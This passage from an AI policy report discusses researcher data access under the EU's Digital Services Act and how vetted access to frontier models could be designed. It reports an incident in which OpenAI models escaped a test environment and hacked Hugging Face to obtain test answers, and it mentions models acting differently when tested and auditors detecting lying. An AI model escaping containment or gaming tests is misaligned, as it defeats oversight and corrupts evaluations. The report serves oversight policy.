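The team would also have to show why it needs internal data. Anyone can put hundreds of election questions to ChatGPT and record the citations, but because the questions are invented, the results do not show what Polish voters asked or how often they saw each source. Voters may also have received different answers, because ChatGPT can draw on its memory of earlier conversations. A small test from outside would strengthen the application by showing what the team can learn without OpenAI's help.

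OpenAI would probably raise privacy concerns first. Questions about an election can reveal political opinions, and Olaizola Rosenblat notes that a user may also disclose health concerns, location or occupation in a single session. Daily totals by website avoid most of these disclosures. For the sampled answers, the team could propose that OpenAI remove the users' own words and provide the rest in a secure processing environment.

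A dispute about Google's search data illustrates how far such objections can go. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, Google has to share search data with rivals. Google failed to have more than 90% of unique queries removed from the data, according to Rijo's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). Netzwoche's *Google wehrt sich gegen Datenzugang für KI- und Suchkonkurrenten* (2026) reports that Google has since appealed, citing users' privacy and security. A similar filter on ChatGPT's data would remove many of the unusual questions that might lead users to obscure sources. Vetted researchers have a stronger claim to detailed data than Google's rivals, because they need less of it and cannot use it commercially.

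OpenAI could also claim that its method of choosing sources is a trade secret, or that its contracts with publishers are confidential. It would have a reasonable security argument as well, since website owners already tailor pages to appear in ChatGPT's answers, and a leak of the selection rules would help anyone trying to plant political propaganda there. These are good reasons to keep the rules out of a publication, but weaker reasons to refuse a team working in a secure environment, because under the delegated act commercial confidentiality generally affects how the company delivers the data, not whether it does.

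If the team filed on 4 January 2027, the 80 working days would end in late April, too late to follow the campaign for the first round of France's presidential election, due the same month, but early enough for Poland's. OpenAI could start providing data in May if it raised no objection. If it used every step of the amendment and mediation process, the dispute could last until about the end of August, even without an extension or a court case. The first year of Article 40(4) suggests a longer wait. The team should ask for past records and for access that runs past election day, so that the study remains useful if the data arrive late.

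### Chat logs, model weights and unreleased models

Chat logs would be the best evidence on some of the most serious risks, such as harm to users' mental health. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a *New York Times* investigation into a case in which ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. Researchers could use logs to measure how common such conversations are. But an applicant would have to establish that ordinary chat is within scope, and then that the research justified reading some of the most private records a company can hold. A request for full conversations would probably fail, but one for statistics, such as how often ChatGPT's safeguards detect signs of a crisis and how ChatGPT then responds, would have a better chance.

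Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce answers, would be harder still to obtain. The delegated act's examples of data do not include them, though the list is open-ended. An applicant would have to name a systemic risk that tests and documents could not explain, and OpenAI could reply that a leak would let others copy the model or remove its safeguards. Internal documentation is a more realistic request, since Germany's Weizenbaum Institute reads Article 40(4) as covering it.

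Researchers probably cannot get data about an unreleased model, because vetted research has to concern systemic risks in the EU and a model that nobody there can use is not yet part of ChatGPT. Some information about future features may still be available. The delegated act mentions tests of new features before release, and OpenAI will have to assess risks before it deploys functions likely to have a critical effect on those risks, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes. A researcher could ask for the results of such tests on a new version of ChatGPT search. Because the rules allow at least 80 working days for the decision, OpenAI would often have released the feature before the researcher received the results.

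## Designing vetted access to frontier models

Article 40 probably does not cover models before their release, and a serious AI incident in 2026 began at that stage. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models, including one still in testing, had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that no independent institution would have discovered the incident if the companies had not disclosed it.

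In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). A vetted-access law would aim to let researchers choose the questions and have a regulator obtain the evidence. Its drafters would have to rework most of the platform rules to fit frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

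### Proposals so far

A month after the Senate hearing, Marcus's *Controlling AI* (2023) called for an approval process before release and compulsory audits by independent outsiders afterwards. In *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) drew directly on Article 40 of the DSA. They found that the EU's AI Act gives researchers no similar right to data, and proposed amending it to give researchers and civil society access to data and models, at least for systems the Act classes as high-risk. They also wanted NGOs and investigative journalists to have access under the DSA, but Article 40(4) still admits only people from research organisations.

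A safe harbour would do less but would be easier to adopt. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. At the time, several companies protected people who reported security holes, such as those allowing unauthorised access to accounts, but most did not protect research into harmful or biased output. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. A 2025 sequel by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a central body to pass reports to every company affected. Both proposals would help people test models they can already use, but neither would open a company's records to them.

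The American bills of 2026 focus on auditors and regulators. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). OpenAI supports it (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). A draft Senate bill would let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). An audit requirement could give outsiders access to a company, but it would not give researchers access to pursue their own questions.

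### How outsiders examine frontier models now

| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsiders | What they can examine | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 92 of the AI Act | The European Commission | The model, including its source code | The Commission can fine it |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The company | The model, before and after release | Signing the code is voluntary |
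| Testing by government institutes | The government | Often unreleased models | No penalty, because testing rests on agreement |
| Companies' researcher programmes | The company | Mostly inputs and outputs | No penalty |
| Embedded evaluation | The company | Unreleased models, training data, internal tests and staff | No penalty, though evaluators may report the limits |

Article 92 is the only one of these with legal force. It lets the Commission evaluate a model when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, but it sets the questions. Signatories to the code of practice are expected to bring in external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. They are also expected not to retaliate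 against evaluators for good-faith testing, which gives evaluators a limited safe harbour.

Everything else depends on the developer's consent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that third parties often had only black-box access (they could send inputs and see outputs). The US and UK government institutes had deeper access, as did two nonprofit evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, in pilots.

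Embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company, is newer. In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators the same access that employees have. Anthropic has begun to give METR this access, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI started a pilot in November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what was promised.

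AI companies also vet customers, such as security firms, before letting them use capabilities that are blocked for the public. Like vetted researcher access, this involves an application and a background check, but the customers use the model for their own work, and the company learns more about them than they learn about the company. A drafter should distinguish this from researcher access, or a developer could count its approved customers as outside scrutiny.

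### Which companies to cover

The data-access rules in the DSA and PATA cover platforms with large numbers of users. A user threshold suits harms that depend on how many people use a service, such as bad medical advice from a popular chatbot, but it would miss a model that only the developer's staff can use.

Lawmakers have mostly identified frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26. A company can estimate this figure before training ends, and a regulator can check it. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss capable models. A threshold based on capability, such as skill at hacking, measures the danger more directly, but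 developers usually run the tests that would determine whether the law applies to them.

The most workable rule would use computing power as the main trigger and let the regulator add other models based on evidence of their capabilities. User numbers could remain as a separate trigger for research into how people use chatbots. The law should also cover companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

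### Who may apply

Article 40's conditions would probably admit METR, but they would exclude Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internals, and Accenture, the consultancy Anthropic chose as an evaluator in September. A strict ban on such firms would shut out much of the relevant skill.

The larger problem is who pays them. Hartmann and colleagues reserve the term "third-party audit" for work by people who have no contract with the developer. By that standard, none of the embedded evaluators is a third party. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. A firm as large as Accenture may not depend on one client's fee, but the client can still decline to renew the contract. A law could admit commercial evaluators provided that a levy on all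 developers pays for their work.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some nonprofit evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research. A duty to disclose funding, like the one in Article 40, would help readers judge such ties. A regulator could also approve teams with different outlooks to study the same model. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, asked for a similar mix in an open letter reported in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

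Vetting should be stricter for applicants who request riskier access. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) proposes graduated levels of trust for access to platform data, and the idea fits AI even better. A doctoral student who wants extra queries to a public model poses little risk, while a team that wants to retrain an unreleased one needs thorough checks.

### Who vets

A Digital Services Coordinator mainly judges eligibility, privacy and the need for data. For a frontier model, someone also has to judge whether the experiment would answer the question and whether the results could help an attacker. PATA's division of labour between a science agency and a regulator is a better starting point.

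Government AI institutes have the technical knowledge to vet projects, but they rely on companies' agreement to test models, so they may hesitate to approve a project that would anger those companies. They may also lack independence from politicians. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI centre, were asked to report informally to a White House office. Secrecy is another problem. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release but previewed it only to selected companies, and more than 25 organisations have asked it to publish the text, according to The Next Web.

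There may be too few competent vetters, since the people who could judge an application often work for the developers or want to apply themselves. A regulator could approve institutions in advance, so that experts need to examine only the project. It could also borrow reviewers from universities abroad and publish their conflicts of interest. These measures would help, but a new scheme would still have to start with few projects.

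### What to open

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that later proposals build on. The table adds usage logs and unreleased models, which matter for the questions vetted researchers are likely to ask.

| What the company opens | What a researcher can do | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box access | Send inputs and read outputs | That a failure exists |
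| Grey-box access | Also see some internal information, such as the probability of each word | How close a model came to a different answer |
| White-box access | Examine the weights and internal computations, and retrain the model | Whether training has left a harmful ability hidden |
| Outside-the-box access | Read code, training data, documents and internal test results | Where a problem came from, and whether the company knew |
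| Usage logs | Study real conversations or totals drawn from them | How often a harm occurs among users |
| Models before release | Test versions from different stages of training | When a problem appeared, and whether it threatens the company's own systems |

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference between black-box and white-box access with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and look for examples, but finding none proves little. White-box access lets the auditor use classifiers to check whether the model's internal state records whether the user is liberal or conservative. If no classifier can recover that information, the model is unlikely to be acting on it.

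Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that black-box testing should be the legal minimum because it shows how the system itself behaves and can be used on any kind of model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view, since some projects could still get more than the minimum access.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much deeper access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors on three tasks, and varied how much of the model each could see, how many examples it had and how large it was:

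- **Unfair treatment.** The auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditor reduced the error much more than seeing inside the model did.
- **Tampering.** The auditor had to notice when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. With only the final prediction, it did no better than guessing. It improved as it saw more of the internals.
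- **Lying.** The auditor judged whether a language model's reply was a lie, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, it scored 0.90 on average. With 100 transcripts and one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that layer, 0.98.

In the lying task, even the auditors with the most data and full access averaged only 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on, and more access sometimes made them worse. The other two tasks used tiny models built for the experiment. A drafter therefore cannot use the study to determine how much access auditing a frontier model requires, but the study weakens the case for any rule that grants one level of access for every purpose.

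Article 40's necessity condition would work well for frontier models. An applicant would explain why the research question needs a certain level of access, and the regulator would grant that level together with enough queries and computing power to use it. The result on tampering also suggests that researchers should query the model directly, because they may be unable to tell whether outputs that a company passes on are genuine.

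White-box work on closed models has barely begun. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that outside evaluators had not yet piloted it. Goodfire is now due to analyse model internals in OpenAI's pilot, though mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The case for giving vetted researchers access to unreleased models is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such testing itself, but the incident supports its point about timing.

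### Where the work happens

Companies object that a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards or sell it to a rival. The secure processing environment, a feature of platform law, partly answers this objection. Casper and colleagues describe two versions for AI. In one, researchers can develop an analysis on a mock model, then send it through a special API while the weights stay on the company's servers. In the other, researchers work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors do at nuclear sites.

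The API is less intrusive but harder to build. Some internal measurements would let a researcher reconstruct the weights, so the company would need a way to challenge particular requests, and a neutral body would have to rule on those challenges. The secure room is the better choice for the most sensitive work. The DSA lets a third party host the data, but doing the same with a frontier model would create a second copy of the weights that thieves could target.

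A company can watch evaluators who work at the company, and a developer that learns the test questions can train its model to pass them without fixing the fault. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI systems*, argue that evaluators therefore need privacy too. But companies have considered having staff observe embedded teams as they work, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* (2026). A law could require full logs but give them to the regulator, which would release them to the company only if it suspected a leak.

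Secure rooms do not prevent misuse of what researchers learn, because someone who discovers how to remove a model's safeguards can remember the method. The usual practice in computer security is to tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the flaw. Some flaws in AI models have no complete fix, so the regulator may have to let researchers publish that a weakness exists but not how to exploit it.

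### Who may publish

The DSA has no check before publication, which is too permissive for a study that could contain instructions for an attack. PATA's review before publication is a better starting point for AI, provided that the AI company does not control the review.

The companies currently have considerable control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise. But Reuters found that both had sought significant control in negotiations because they feared for their trade secrets. One person who had dealt with the companies said that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

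Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a contract can govern what an outside evaluator publishes. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In return, Apollo may explain how any redaction or refusal weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the pilot.

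The right is worth copying into law because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one. But it leaves the company to decide what is confidential. The delegated act handles trade secrets better, by giving that decision to the coordinator. An AI law could do the same for publication by giving the company a short deadline to propose cuts and having a regulator decide on them.

### How to punish refusal

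The Commission can fine a company that refuses an evaluation under the AI Act, as it can under the DSA. The AI Act fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines are easy to extend from platforms to AI developers, but a developer racing its competitors might prefer to pay one and release its model on time. PATA's rule letting researchers ask a court for data would help when a regulator is slow to act.

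If researchers are given access before a model's release, regulators can impose a stronger penalty by forbidding the release until the company cooperates. But this penalty would turn every dispute over access into a dispute over a product launch, and would give rivals a reason to encourage applications that could delay the launch. Regulators should therefore reserve it for repeated refusals, or for studies that bear on whether the model is safe to release.

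A company can also refuse access indirectly, by deleting records or closing a critic's account. It should have to preserve the relevant models and logs from the day it learns of an application. The Evaluator Forum's letter also called for protection against retaliation, which a statutory safe harbour could provide for both vetted and unvetted researchers.

### Vetting between releases

The procedure for platforms is too slow for AI. The refused application about TikTok was under review from 28 October 2025 to 19 February 2026. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. If a researcher had applied to study GPT-5.1 on the day it came out, an 80-working-day review would have run until March, but GPT-5.2 came out after 29 days.

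Faster vetting alone would not let researchers finish before the next release, because the research also takes time. Apollo's six-person team will spend four months at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Charnock and colleagues expect experimental white-box methods to require more than 20 business days.

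A regulator could approve a team and its security arrangements once, then let the team study successive models for a year or two. For each new model, the regulator would need to check only what had changed, which might take days. Access to models in training would let the team start even earlier. For slower projects, the company could keep old versions available in the secure environment, since a finding about how a training method produces deception may remain useful after the company replaces the model.
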